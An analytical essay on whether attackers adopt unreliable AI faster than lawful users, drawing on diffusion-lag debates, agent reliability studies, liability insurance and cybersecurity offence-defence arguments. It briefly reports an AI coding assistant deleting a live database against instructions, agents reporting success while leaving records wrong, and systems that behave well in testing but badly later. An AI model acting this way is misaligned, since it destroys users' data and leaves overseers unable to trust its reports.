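# The reliability asymmetry between beneficial adoption and malicious use of AI

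## What diffusion lag is and what the reliability asymmetry claims

The reliability asymmetry is the claim that people who use artificial intelligence (AI) to harm others can work with systems that fail too often for lawful users. A hospital cannot rely on software that gets one dose in five wrong, while a fraudster who sends ten thousand messages may make money if a handful of them work. The claim is an objection to a common view that inventions take a long time to spread, which gives governments, firms and the public time to prepare for the dangers. The delay between a new AI capability and its widespread use is called diffusion lag. If attackers can start before the technology is dependable, they may not face this delay.

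The word "attacker" covers anyone from a fraudster to a state agency. A lawful adopter is a person or organisation that uses AI for legitimate purposes and is accountable for its errors.

### Four stages from invention to diffusion

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, give a widely discussed account of AI's diffusion lag in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay that the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. They compare AI with electricity and the internet, and they distinguish four things that people often confuse. Invention is the development of new methods, such as large language models (the systems behind chatbots), that extend what AI can do. Innovation is the development of products and applications that consumers and businesses can use. Adoption is the decision by one person, team or firm to use a technology. Diffusion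 is the broader social process through which adoption rises, and for a disruptive technology it may require changes to firms, social norms and laws.

For example, some software listens to medical appointments and drafts the doctor's notes. The language model inside it is the invention, and the note-taking product is the innovation. A clinic that buys the product has adopted it. Diffusion is the period in which most clinics start using it and insurers and courts work out who is responsible for mistakes in the notes.

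Each stage has its own limits on speed, so a leap in invention may not speed up the later stages. In a follow-up guide on their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor therefore warn readers not to treat a disappointing new model as evidence for their thesis, or an impressive one as evidence against it. They expect gradual effects even if capabilities keep advancing rapidly. Their main historical example is the electrification of factories, which they take from the economic historian Paul David. Nearly forty years after Edison opened his first central generating station, the gains were still hard to find in productivity statistics. To get those gains, factory owners had to redesign their buildings around the production line and change how they hired, trained and organised workers.

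Availability is therefore a poor measure of diffusion. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a survey in which 40% of American adults had used generative AI by August 2024, but that use made up only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Those figures are old, but having a tool is still different from reorganising work around it.

### Capability and reliability

A system is capable of a task if it can ever succeed at it. Its reliability is how consistently it succeeds. A car that drives itself across a city once has shown that it is capable of the trip, but a taxi company needs it to succeed on nearly every trip. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop because safety limited how far engineers could scale up each round of testing on real roads.

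Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, measured this gap in AI agents, systems that carry out tasks by taking actions such as browsing the web or editing a database. They ran 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, five times each on 165 general-assistant tasks and 26 simulated airline customer-service tasks. Agents that could solve a task often failed on some of their attempts. Overall reliability improved only slightly over two years of model releases, with moderate gains in customer service and hardly any on the assistant tasks. The study used only two benchmarks, with one software set-up for each, and left out adversarial attacks. Its results are evidence about ordinary work, and so about the position of lawful adopters.

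The same system can look good to one user and useless to another, depending on whether they need one success or consistent success. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ, which researchers call pass@k. The chance that all k succeed is pᵏ, which they call pass^k. With p at 0.6 and five attempts, pass@k is 99% and pass^k is about 8%. An airline that lets an agent issue refunds cares about the 8%, while an attacker who needs one success may care only about the 99%.

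Independence is a large assumption, however. An agent that always solves the same 60 tasks out of 100 has the same average accuracy as one that solves each of the 100 with probability 0.6. Rabanser and colleagues' outcome-consistency score, the average of (2p − 1)² over all tasks, is 1 for the first agent and 0.04 for the second. Retrying helps with the second agent, but the first fails the same 40 tasks however often it tries.

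How much consistency a user needs also depends on whether someone checks the work. Rabanser and colleagues observe that an agent that succeeds 90% of the time but fails unpredictably may be a useful assistant, since a person reviews its output, and still be unacceptable as an autonomous system. A user's adoption threshold is the lowest success rate at which AI is worth using for them. The reliability asymmetry is the claim that attackers have a lower adoption threshold than lawful adopters.

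### The diffusion-lag argument and the premise in dispute

The diffusion-lag argument runs as follows.

1. AI has large effects on the world only when people deploy it.
2. Deployment is slow.
3. So the large effects of AI, harms included, will come slowly.

In the 2025 essay, Narayanan and Kapoor state both premises: benefits and risks arise "primarily from AI deployment rather than from development", and diffusion takes decades. They attribute the slow pace to safety demands, regulation and the speed at which organisations change. In their 2026 reply to the journalist Derek Thompson, which is also from the Knight First Amendment Institute, they base their argument about misuse on the strength of defences, and they grant that an attacker can cause harm without going through organisational adoption. They do not claim that slow diffusion is a general protection against early harm.

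"Deployment" can mean two things in this argument. Premise 1 is most plausible if it means that at least one person uses the system, but Premise 2 is most plausible if it means use across an economy, since one person can start using a chatbot in an afternoon. The ambiguity is harmless for effects that need many users, such as a rise in national productivity, but it leaves a serious gap in the argument for harms that a few users can cause.

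Under the reliability asymmetry, premise 1 still holds, because an AI system can't defraud anyone if nobody uses it. Premise 2 also holds for hospitals, banks and airlines, but not for attackers. Attackers still depend on invention and on somebody turning a model into a working tool, but they can start with a tool that a lawful firm would test for another year.

Tolerance of failure is only one possible reason attackers adopt AI quickly. An attacker may also have no staff to retrain and no regulator to satisfy, and these advantages would remain even if AI never made mistakes. Strictly, the reliability asymmetry concerns only the delay from waiting for AI to become reliable, so it does not by itself imply that attackers avoid all other delays.

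Some critics reject premise 2 for lawful users too. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that expects very rapid progress, does so in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, its reply to Narayanan and Kapoor. The group argues that the most aggressive users set the speed of adoption, while Narayanan and Kapoor look at the most cautious. It cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, although hospitals were still wary of AI prediction tools. The two sides are partly measuring different things, since a doctor can adopt a chatbot without the hospital changing its procedures. If the AI Futures Project is right, though, the lag is short for everyone and the asymmetry matters less.

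### What proponents of the asymmetry say

Most statements of the asymmetry come from computer security and compare attackers with defenders. Guo, Potter and colleagues (2025) argue in *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape* that attackers have "much higher error tolerance when adopting new technologies", because they lose little when an attack fails and can adjust it or run it again. They can therefore use tools that are still early in development. A defender who installs an AI threat detector is harmed by both types of error, because false alarms disrupt normal work and a single missed attack can undo the whole defence.

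Guo and colleagues list this advantage alongside others that do not depend on tolerating failure. Defenders must guard every weak point while an attacker needs only one, and remediation (developing, testing and installing the fix for a known weakness) is slow. These points support a forecast that AI will help attackers more than defenders in the short term, though the researchers expect this may reverse later. The other advantages would exist even if attackers and defenders used equally dependable tools, so evidence for them is not automatically evidence for the reliability asymmetry.

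Defenders are also a small part of the lawful economy. A hospital that buys AI to read scans is a lawful adopter, but it is not using the AI to stop an attack. The asymmetry could therefore lead attackers to start using AI before most of the economy does, before their opponents do, or both. Only a head start over their opponents gives attackers an advantage in a contest, but either head start means that misuse can spread quickly even when economic change is slow.

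*The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (Lohn, 2025) gives a more guarded version of the claim. Lohn, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, collected nine arguments for an attacker's advantage and nine for a defender's. He accepts that defence requires reliability and that attackers are probably more tolerant of failure, but adds that a failed attack can reveal the attacker's intent, infrastructure or capabilities. The loss that attackers personally bear when an attempt fails is therefore low for some and considerable for others.

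Direct tests are scarce. *Cybersecurity AI* (2025) reports near-parity between AI attackers and AI defenders in contests where they faced live opponents and were scored on keeping their systems running. This is evidence against any simple claim that AI favours attack. It is weaker evidence about diffusion lag, because the contests lacked frictions such as staged patching and conflicts between software components. The paper recommends adding these frictions to future tests.

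### A strong and a weak reading

People who invoke the asymmetry may mean that diffusion lag gives no protection against misuse (the strong reading), or only that it gives less protection against misuse than against other harms (the weak reading).

Suppose, for illustration, that lawful adopters take twenty years to put a capability to wide use and attackers take two. The weak reading is then correct, but the strong one is false, because two years still gives a software company time to repair its products or a bank time to change how it verifies a payment. If attackers take two weeks, the strong reading is close to true.

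One substantial delay that attackers cannot avoid is enough to refute the strong reading, but refuting the weak one requires showing that attackers wait about as long as everybody else. The weak reading is enough to show that a forecast of slow job losses cannot also serve as a forecast of slow misuse. Concluding that defenders have no time to prepare after a capability appears requires the strong reading. Whether either reading holds may also depend on the crime, since an attacker who can choose among thousands of targets is in a different position from one who must succeed against a specific target.

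### Why misuse differs from accidents and misalignment

Misuse is harm that a user intends, while an accident is harm that nobody intends. Narayanan and Kapoor treat misalignment separately, as a case where the system acts against the intent of its developer or user because what they specified or commanded did not match what they wanted.

Accidents depend directly on lawful deployment. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a tool from the medical software company Epic for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in the company's own validation but then missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. A hospital that had not installed it did not face this risk. Slow adoption limits the number of places where such accidents can happen and gives early users time to discover the fault.

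The link is less secure for misalignment. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a system must perform well in minor roles before anyone trusts it with major ones. For example, people would stop using a robot that broke traffic laws because its owner asked for paperclips as quickly as possible. This filter works only if bad behaviour shows up early, so it would not catch a system that behaves well in testing and badly afterwards. The AI Futures Project also expects AI laboratories to be among the first heavy users of their own systems, with little regulation to slow them. A misaligned system could then start causing harm inside a laboratory long before the wider economy had adopted anything similar.

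Misuse does not require such trust. The attacker chooses the purpose and decides what the system may do, and the victim need not have adopted AI. A company that keeps its records on paper can still lose money to an email that a language model wrote. Some attacks, however, work through AI that the victim has deployed. Guo and colleagues give the example of a customer-service chatbot that an attacker manipulates into paying a wrong refund. Slow lawful adoption limits these attacks, since a firm without a chatbot cannot lose money through one.

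### Three replies

There are three main positions in the debate over whether diffusion lag protects against misuse. One, held by Guo and colleagues, is that attackers escape the delays. Another is that attackers face delays of their own, and Lohn lists several possible delays, including the time it takes to prepare an attack. Narayanan and Kapoor argue instead that defences matter more than the speed of adoption. They focus on whether a capability helps attackers or defenders more (the offence-defence balance) and how well society can withstand harm and recover from it (resilience). Their position is compatible with either view of the delays, since an attacker's speed doesn't determine how strong a defence it meets.

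## Why lawful adoption waits for reliability, liability cover and integration

The claim that attackers can start early depends on lawful users starting late. Lawful users have reason to wait because AI systems fail too often for many jobs, somebody has to pay for the failures, and fitting a new system into existing work takes time. A short calculation shows how much these obstacles matter for a given task.

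### The adoption threshold

Suppose a firm wants to give a task to an AI system and let the result stand without review. Let B be the gain from a success, compared with not using the system. Let L be the loss that the firm itself bears when an attempt fails, and c the cost of each attempt, which the firm pays either way. If the system succeeds with probability p, the average result of one attempt is

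pB − (1 − p)L − c.

Using the system pays when this amount is above zero, which means that

p > (L + c)/(L + B).

The right-hand side is the adoption threshold. If L is much larger than B, the threshold is close to 100% even when attempts are free. If c is larger than B, the threshold is above 100%, so no success rate is high enough.

Suppose a company is considering using an agent to settle customer requests. Each correct settlement saves $5 of staff time, each wrong one costs the company $495, and the running cost is negligible. The agent breaks even at a success rate of 495/500, or 99%. With a 98% success rate, it would save $490 and lose $990 over a hundred requests.

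### How often AI systems fail at ordinary work

Some work requires reliability well above 99%. In *New Paper*, a plain-language account of their agent measurements, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan estimate that autonomous systems in high-stakes settings need to be right 99.9% to 99.999% of the time before unreliability stops being a problem. Aviation is stricter still, with a target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours.

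Current agents are far below these levels even on routine office work. In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) ran 18 models 20 times each on 507 simulated business tasks, such as changing a booking or updating an insurance claim. They judged each attempt mainly by the state of the company's records at the end, so an agent that changed the wrong record failed even if its message to the customer was convincing. Claude Opus 5, the best performer, succeeded on 66.5% of attempts but completed only 47.5% of the tasks correctly all 20 times. Qwen3.8-27B, a much smaller model, solved 89% of the tasks at least once but only 11% every time. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) reports a similar gap for agents that operate ordinary computer software, which solved about 78% of tasks at least once in ten tries and about 36% on all ten.

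The result for Claude Opus 5 is better for lawful users than it looks, because the model's successes must be concentrated in tasks that it nearly always completes. If every task had the same 66.5% chance of success on each independent attempt, the model would have got almost none of them right 20 times in a row (0.665²⁰ is about 0.03%). A firm that could identify the reliable tasks in advance could give them to the model and keep the rest for its staff.

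It is difficult, however, to identify the tasks that an agent can do reliably. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded on 69% of attempts in retail but only 8% in car insurance, so a firm can infer little from an agent's record in another business. Newer models are not always better either. GPT-6 Astra scored 58% overall, below the older GPT-5.4 at 65%. A firm also can't rely on an agent's own confidence. Rabanser and colleagues found that on general-assistant tasks the newest models were no better than earlier ones at telling their own successes from their failures, and some were worse. Many models also did worse when the researchers reworded an instruction without changing its meaning. A firm therefore has to test the agent on the firm's own tasks, in the words its customers use.

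Success rates on real work could be lower or higher than on the simulated tasks. Li and colleagues used made-up records and cooperative simulated customers, and real customers may be less helpful. But a company can tune a model to its own procedures. When the researchers trained Qwen3.8-27B further in their simulated environment, its success rate rose from 52% to 61%, which is a useful gain but still leaves the model far from 99%.

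Testing also has to resemble the real work, as the Epic sepsis tool shows. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which are used to treat sepsis. In old patient records, the tool could therefore "predict" sepsis partly because a doctor had already suspected it. On a hospital ward, a warning is useful only before the doctor acts, when that clue isn't available. In use, the tool missed cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alerts. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that such errors are hard to catch in complex models with many inputs. They had earlier compiled a list of about 50 applications that predict people's behaviour to make decisions about them, such as criminal risk assessment. Most of these used decades-old statistical techniques, and none used modern methods such as transformers, the design behind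 today's language models.

Self-driving cars show why good testing can take so long. Narayanan and Kapoor compare them with AlphaZero, a program that learned chess in hours by playing against itself. The cars improved through a similar loop, in which better software allowed them to drive in more realistic conditions, which produced data for improving the software again. But engineers had to test the cars cautiously for two decades because crashes, unlike lost chess games, can hurt people. Real use also reveals faults that nobody thought to test for. *Lab vs. Life*, a commentary on the essay, describes driverless Waymo taxis that crowded into a parking lot in the middle of the night and honked at one another incessantly.

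This part of the delay could shrink quickly. Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan concede that a straight line through their early data would take agents to full reliability in three years. They reject this projection because they expect each tenfold cut in failures to be about as hard as the last, so that going from 99% to 99.9% takes as much effort as from 90% to 99%. That expectation is reasonable but could be wrong, so the case for slow lawful adoption is stronger if it does not rest on reliability alone.

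### Who pays for an error

L is the loss the user bears, so it depends on the law as well as the damage. Rabanser and colleagues cite a ruling from a tribunal in British Columbia that companies remain liable for the information their chatbots provide. If a company could instead hold its software supplier liable for every mistake, it could tolerate many more of them.

Some companies may already have insurance for AI errors without having asked for it. Attorney Alana McMullin told Insurance Journal (2026) that traditional liability policies may cover AI risks simply because they don't exclude them. The industry calls this silent coverage, and insurers are now preparing to end it. Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced three optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. The broadest removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal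 and advertising injury from a general liability policy. Another removes only personal and advertising injury, and the third applies to injury and damage from a firm's products and completed work.

These exclusions could apply broadly. Big I's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*, a notice from an association of insurance agents, quotes Verisk's definition of generative AI, which includes any machine-learning system that can create content or responses, such as text or code. Customer-service chatbots and coding assistants would both qualify. The insurer Berkley has gone further with an "absolute" exclusion for policies that protect company directors and professionals. It applies even when the policyholder fails to notice that a third party's content came from AI.

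Nobody yet knows how many policies will contain such exclusions, and so far firms face uncertain cover more than a general refusal to insure them. McMullin expects insurers to adopt some version quickly in most kinds of cover, but she adds that broad exclusions may drive customers away and that some insurers may prefer to charge extra for the risk. The law firm Jones Day (2026) notes that the general liability exclusion is optional and that other policies may still pay for some AI losses, such as a supply-chain disruption after a logistics platform fails. Insurance Journal also reports that AI-related lawsuits rose by 978% between 2021 and 2025, but this is weak evidence about the cost of failed tasks because much of the litigation concerns matters such as copyright, patents and privacy.

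The effect of insurance on adoption depends on who pays for it. Suppose the company with the customer-service agent has silent coverage, which pays all but $45 of each $495 loss at no extra premium. The company's threshold falls from 99% to 45/50, or 90%, because the insurer is unknowingly subsidising the agent's mistakes. An exclusion puts the threshold back at 99%. If the insurer instead charges a premium equal to its average payout, the company's average costs are the same as without insurance, so the threshold also stays at 99%.

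Properly priced insurance still helps adoption, because the threshold formula uses averages and leaves out the risk of ruin. A small firm may sensibly turn down a use of AI that is profitable on average if one bad outcome would bankrupt it. Insurance replaces that risk with a regular premium, so it matters most for errors that are unlikely but very expensive. Joe Lam of Verisk, who helped write the exclusions, defends them by arguing that an insurer that cannot exclude AI may decline to insure the business at all.

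Regulation can delay adoption even when it makes financial sense to adopt. A hospital cannot lawfully skip clearance for a device just because it expects the device to save money. Narayanan and Kapoor cite the US Food and Drug Administration's supervision of medical devices and the strict requirements for high-risk systems in the European Union's AI Act. They think slow adoption will remain normal in high-consequence work for this reason, though they take seriously the complaint that existing rules are already too burdensome.

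Firms may also set their own requirements. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) proposes that testers fix minimum acceptable results before they start, run each task repeatedly, and report each measure separately, so that an agent could not make up for breaking rules by finishing more tasks. If financial firms adopted this proposal, an agent would need to pass a whole set of tests before starting work.

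### Fitting AI into existing work

A reliable and insured system may still be of little use to an organisation that has not changed how it works. Paul David's history of electrification is the standard example. In explaining the forty-year delay, Narayanan and Kapoor stress that factory owners found no substantial efficiency gains from electricity at first. The gains came only after owners redesigned their factories and learned to run them through experiments across different industries. Workers in the redesigned factories ended up with more autonomy. An owner who declined to install electric motors in an old building may have been making a sound decision.

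In the adoption threshold, B can be small at first and grow as the organisation changes. Reorganising also has a cost, which the firm must recover over many successful tasks. Two firms with the same agent and success rate can therefore reach different decisions about adopting it.

Some of the information an AI system needs is also hard to get. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that much of the knowledge in organisations is tacit, meaning that nobody has written it down. An experienced claims handler, for example, may know which garages inflate their bills. Developers may have to learn this knowledge by working with each industry, and sometimes with each firm. Companies may be reluctant to share sensitive data with an AI developer, and privacy rules may forbid it in fields such as health care.

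Li and colleagues' results fit this account but don't prove it. Across 14 models, the average success rate was 59% in retail and 33% in car insurance. The researchers suggest that models may be more familiar with standard shop procedures. But the retail agents also had the shortest rulebook, at 945 words compared with 2,471 for car insurance, which could explain some of the difference. The rules in both cases were written down, while an agent in a real company would also have to follow unwritten ones.

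*Lab vs. Life* offers two arguments that integration will be faster this time. The first is that AI is unusually flexible. Factories had to adapt to the electric motor, but an AI system might adapt itself to the job, much as a new employee learns how an office works. The second is that competition may force cautious firms to move faster, because start-ups, or companies in countries with few rules, could adopt AI early and take their customers.

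Survey evidence suggests that organisations still have to do much of the adapting. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports on a survey of 1,719 people by the consultancy McKinsey in May and June. Six percent of respondents said that AI had brought their organisation significant value and at least 5% of its operating profit. Nearly three quarters of this group had fundamentally redesigned their workflows around AI, compared with a quarter of the others. Respondents judged their own success, firms that are good at redesigning work may be good at many other things, and McKinsey sells advice on this kind of change. Still, one would expect this pattern if AI resembled electricity in this respect.

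### Paying for a check

A lawful firm can use AI before it is reliable enough to work alone by paying somebody to check the output. Suppose the company in the earlier example spends $2 on a human review of each settlement, and the reviewer catches every failure before it causes any further loss. L falls to zero and c rises to $2, so the threshold drops from 99% to 2/5, or 40%. With an agent that succeeds 60% of the time, the company would gain an average of $1 per request with the check and lose $195 without it.

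The company would keep the reviewer for a long time. Removing the check saves $2 per request but exposes the company to an average loss of (1 − p) × $495, so it is worthwhile only when p is above about 99.6%. In this example, the company can adopt AI when p is 40% but should not let it work unchecked until p passes that higher threshold. Partial adoption may come decades before full automation, or only a few years before it, depending on how fast reliability improves.

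These figures assume a perfect reviewer. If the reviewer misses one failure in ten, each failure still costs the company an average of $49.50, and the threshold rises from 40% to about 94%. If each check costs $5, it uses up the whole gain from a success, so the company might as well leave the work to its staff.

Errors in office work can be hard to see. Many of the failed attempts that Li and colleagues recorded ended cleanly, after actions the software had accepted as valid. In about 10% of failures, on average across models, the agent had made a change that left the records wrong, sometimes while reporting success. A reviewer who read only the agent's closing message would approve some of these, so an adequate check would have to include the records. Lawful adopters can pay to work around unreliability, but the cost varies greatly from one task to another.

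### Adoption in 2025 and 2026

In a 2026 survey by Tinkoff and colleagues, nearly nine in ten respondents said that their organisation regularly used AI for at least one function, but fewer said that it was scaling AI agents. Among respondents from organisations with over $1 billion in annual revenue, 40% said they were scaling agents in at least one part of the business, up from 27% in 2025. Among smaller organisations the share was flat at 22%.

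Although 80% of respondents said that AI had made them personally more productive, 37% credited it with any contribution to their organisation's operating profit, about the same share as a year earlier. In 2025, 32% of respondents predicted that AI would reduce their workforce within a year, but in 2026 only 14% reported that it had.

The rise from 27% to 40% in one year fits the electrification story better than a simple claim that lawful organisations are slow to start using AI. Firms have bought the technology but are still reorganising their work around it, as factories did with electric motors. The figures are self-reported, and a firm may count as "scaling" agents when it uses them in a single department. About a fifth of respondents said that running costs had limited their organisation's use of AI, so c is not always small enough to ignore.

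### Fast adoption in coding

Software development is the clearest case of lawful users adopting AI before it is reliable. In the McKinsey survey, 31% of respondents from large organisations said they were scaling coding agents. Across all organisations, 32% said they had decided not to buy at least one software product or feature because they could build it themselves with such tools.

Coding agents have spread even though they often fail. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026) tested agents on engineering tasks in unfamiliar codebases, giving each agent five runs per task. Claude Opus 5.5 earned full credit on 26.6% of its runs and GPT-6 Astra on 23.4%, while no other model exceeded 8.6%. Claude Opus 5.5 fully solved 47 tasks at least once, compared with 36 for GPT-6 Astra, but GPT-6 Astra solved 15 tasks on all five runs, compared with 9 for Claude Opus 5.5. A programmer who can test several attempts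 and keep the best might therefore prefer Claude Opus 5.5, while one who needs the first attempt to be right might prefer GPT-6 Astra.

Programmers are often in the first position, because they can run automated tests on code and discard it if it fails, before any customer sees it. Rabanser and colleagues attribute the wide use of coding assistants to this kind of review. Suppose working code saves $50 of a programmer's time, each attempt costs $5 to generate and test, and a failed draft does no further harm. The adoption threshold is then a success rate of 5/50, or 10%, so an agent that succeeds on a quarter of its attempts is well worth using.

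A coding agent's mistakes can't always be discarded before they do damage, though. Rabanser and colleagues also describe how an AI assistant from the software company Replit deleted a live database despite instructions not to. A firm that lets an agent draft code may therefore have good reason to deny it access to customer data.

The speed of adoption may therefore depend more on the loss an error causes, including the effort of catching it, than on whether the user is acting lawfully. A programmer and a hospital are both lawful adopters, but the programmer can benefit from a tool that fails three times out of four, while the hospital may have to reject one that fails once in a hundred. Lawfulness still matters because customers, courts and regulators can penalize a lawful firm for its mistakes, which raises L. The same formula gives an attacker's threshold, which is lower only if the attacker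 loses little from failed attacks.

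## The case that attackers escape these delays

Some people argue that attackers escape the delays in lawful adoption because a failed attack does them very little harm. In *Why AI's current weaknesses help offense first*, an essay on AI in computer security, Bulut writes, "Attackers can afford to be wrong a lot. Defenders can't." In terms of the adoption threshold, L is close to zero for an attacker and large for many lawful users, so an attacker could profit from a tool years before a hospital or a bank could.

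### The attacker's threshold

The threshold is (L + c)/(L + B) for any user. Suppose a fraudster has an AI system write to strangers and converse with anyone who answers. Each successful fraud brings in $2,000, each attempt costs $2, and a failed attempt has no further consequences. L is then zero, and the threshold is 2/2,000, or one victim in a thousand attempts (0.1%). The company that used an agent to settle customer requests needed a success rate of 99%. At a success rate of 1%, the fraudster would spend $2,000 on a thousand attempts and take in about $20,000.

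This result depends heavily on the assumption that failures are free. Even small losses matter to someone who expects to fail hundreds of times for each success. If every failure costs the fraudster a $20 email account, the threshold rises to 22/2,020, or about 1.1%, more than ten times as high. With a loss of $200 per failure, the threshold is about 9%, and with a loss of $2,000 it is 50%.

The cost of each attempt matters too. In the talk *Frontier AI in Cybersecurity*, Song (2025), one of Guo's co-authors, puts the cost of finding a previously unknown software flaw with a leading model at "a few dollars". If the best capabilities come to need much more computing power, c will rise for everyone but may not hurt both sides equally. In *Tipping the Scales*, a report for the think tank Center for a New American Security, Withers (2025) warns that defenders may be unable to afford the strongest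 AI for every system they must protect. An attacker can spend the same money on a few chosen systems.

### Why a failure can cost the attacker so little

L includes only what the user loses, and the victim bears most of the damage from a botched attack. Suppose a criminal uses an AI-written program to lock a hospital's files for ransom, but the program destroys them instead. The attack has failed because the criminal gets no ransom, but the hospital bears the loss of its records. If a software supplier had destroyed the same files by accident, the hospital could have sued, and the damage would have become part of the supplier's L.

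A lawsuit has this effect only if the victim can find the person responsible and make them pay. The economist Steven Shavell analysed the problem of making them pay in "The Judgment Proof Problem" (1986). People are judgment proof if they have too little money to pay for the harm they cause. Someone with $10,000 who causes $1 million of damage can lose at most $10,000 in court, so the threat of a lawsuit gives them too little reason to be careful. They also have less reason to buy liability insurance, because it would mostly cover losses they could never have paid.

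Shavell's argument applies to anyone who may injure others, including a small company with a dangerous product. Many attackers are in a similar position because nobody can identify them or because their governments will not cooperate with foreign courts, so even a wealthy fraudster may never have to pay anything. Prison can still deter people who cannot pay, but only if the police can catch them, and failed attempts sometimes help investigators do so.

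Withers applies a similar argument to unreliable AI. Defenders and responsible users have to keep their systems under control, while attackers lose less when a system fails. Withers expects the advantage to be largest for attackers who tolerate harm to people or systems other than their target. If this is right, unreliable AI also favours reckless attackers over careful ones. An intelligence agency that wants to stay hidden and avoid disrupting hospitals may reject a tool that a criminal gang would use.

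Some attackers accepted enormous collateral damage before the current generation of AI. Withers includes the NotPetya malware of 2017 among Russia's cyberattacks. It looked like ransomware, but victims had no way to recover their files. It first hit Ukrainian businesses, then spread around the world and caused more than $10 billion of damage. A lawful company responsible for a tenth of that would have faced ruinous claims. NotPetya is evidence that some attackers tolerate this kind of damage, but not of how many do.

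### Other delays that attackers can skip

Attackers also avoid delays unrelated to AI's mistakes. A fraudster can skip procurement and compliance, and has no customers to reassure.

Trust may be a particularly high barrier for lawful users. Bulut argues that people forgive human mistakes more readily than automated ones. The self-driving taxi company Cruise lost its California driverless permit and suspended operations nationwide after one of its cars was involved in a 2023 crash that seriously injured a pedestrian. Human drivers are involved in tens of thousands of deaths in the United States every year without a comparable reaction. Bulut expects security teams to react in a similar way. If an analyst disconnects the wrong computer during an attack, the team reviews what happened, but if an AI agent does so, the team tends to stop using it. Bulut grants that this is partly reasonable, because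 an automated system can repeat a mistake many times. Even so, attackers can use any AI that is profitable, while defenders may have to wait for one that is better than the people it replaces.

Attackers can also take over tools that lawful developers built. Guo and colleagues list "equivalence classes", their term for defensive capabilities that also help attackers. Software that scans a company's network for flaws can show a criminal where to break in. An agent that installs security updates automatically could install malicious software instead. Attackers may therefore avoid much of the work of turning a new model into a useful product.

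### Three asymmetries in computer security

Guo and colleagues describe three asymmetries between attackers and defenders, in the consequences of failure, the work of repairing systems, and the relative importance of scale and reliability.

Their argument about the consequences of failure is the reliability asymmetry itself. Besides threat detectors, they give the example of automatic patching, in which AI writes code to repair a security flaw. A defender has to make sure the code works before installing it, and the researchers think this will inevitably require people. The defender therefore has to check the code or accept a large L, while an attacker whose AI writes a faulty exploit (code that takes advantage of a flaw) can often avoid both.

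The repair asymmetry arises because defenders are slow to fix their systems. A hospital can take more than a year to install a finished fix, and some old systems never receive a fix. Meanwhile, attackers can study new patches and public information about old systems, then attack the machines that remain exposed. The delay gives attackers with unreliable tools more time to keep trying.

The third asymmetry arises because attackers care most about scale and defenders about reliability. An attack that fails against one system may succeed against another, and AI lets an attacker try many systems with little extra labour. Guo and colleagues mention Mirai, a botnet (a network of hijacked devices), as an example of attacks on thousands or millions of systems at once. Defenders have more trouble using the same models because they cannot tell why a model has flagged a program as malicious or predict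 when it will be wrong.

The argument from scale is convincing for opportunistic attacks, in which the attacker exploits whichever targets turn out to be weak. It is much less convincing for targeted espionage, because breaking into a thousand other offices would not help a spy who needs the files of one particular ministry.

### Variation as a free search

AI models can give different answers to the same question, and Bulut argues that this variation directly helps attackers, since one answer in ten may be far better than the rest. An attacker can request twenty phishing messages (messages that trick people into giving up money or passwords) and edit the best one, or request ten versions of a malicious program and see whether any gets past the victim's defences. Bulut calls this "in some sense a free search" and gives the example of an espionage campaign reported by Anthropic in 2025, in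 which the AI sometimes invented credentials but remained useful to the attackers.

The search still takes some work, because somebody has to recognise the good answer. A person choosing between phishing messages can do this quickly, and in some attacks the victim's response shows the attacker what worked, as when a message brings in a password.

The same variation often harms defenders. An invented detail in a report about an attack can lead investigators to the wrong computer. Inconsistent advice makes a system harder to test and audit, and a mistaken automatic response can shut down a working business. Defenders need testable systems that behave within known limits, but Bulut does not conclude that these systems must be perfectly predictable, since human analysts also get tired and disagree with one another.

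Defenders can use variation too when results are easy to check. Bulut's example is Big Sleep, a Google project whose AI agent found a real, exploitable flaw in SQLite, a widely used database program. Automated testing tools and human reviewers checked the agent's claims. A company that searches its own code this way can throw out bad guesses, just as an attacker does. Suppose finding a flaw is worth $2,000 to the company, each search costs $2, and an automatic test rejects false reports at no extra cost. The company's threshold is then 0.1%, the same as the fraudster's.

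Defenders are at a disadvantage when they have to act on the AI's output, for example by blocking traffic or changing software that customers are using. Bulut recommends letting models suggest ideas freely but strictly limiting what they can do, checking their claims against data from the defender's own network, and keeping a way to undo their actions. Bulut thinks defenders could eventually gain more from AI than attackers, because defenders control the networks they defend.

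In the Center for a New American Security report, Withers writes that AI has so far helped defenders on balance, and that whether future tools favour attack or defence "is not predetermined".

### What security experts expect

A later version of Guo and colleagues' paper includes a survey of AI and security researchers and practitioners. The team emailed colleagues in universities and industry and asked them to pass the survey on. Of the 129 people who opened it, 34 completed it. Respondents did not all receive the same questions, and no question had more than 46 answers.

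The respondents thought AI was already helping attackers more than defenders. On a five-point scale of effectiveness, they rated AI 3.2 on average for helping to attack computer systems and 2.7 for helping to defend them. The gap was wider for attacks on people, such as impersonation and fraud, at 3.7 for attack and 2.4 for defence.

The experts also rated the future balance on a scale from 0 (only attackers benefit from AI) to 100 (only defenders benefit), with 50 as parity. The average was 34.2 for two years ahead, 43.6 for five years and 49.8 for ten. Answers varied widely, with standard deviations between 21 and 26 points, so the ten-year average does not mean that most experts expect parity. About 29% thought AI would favour defenders even within two years.

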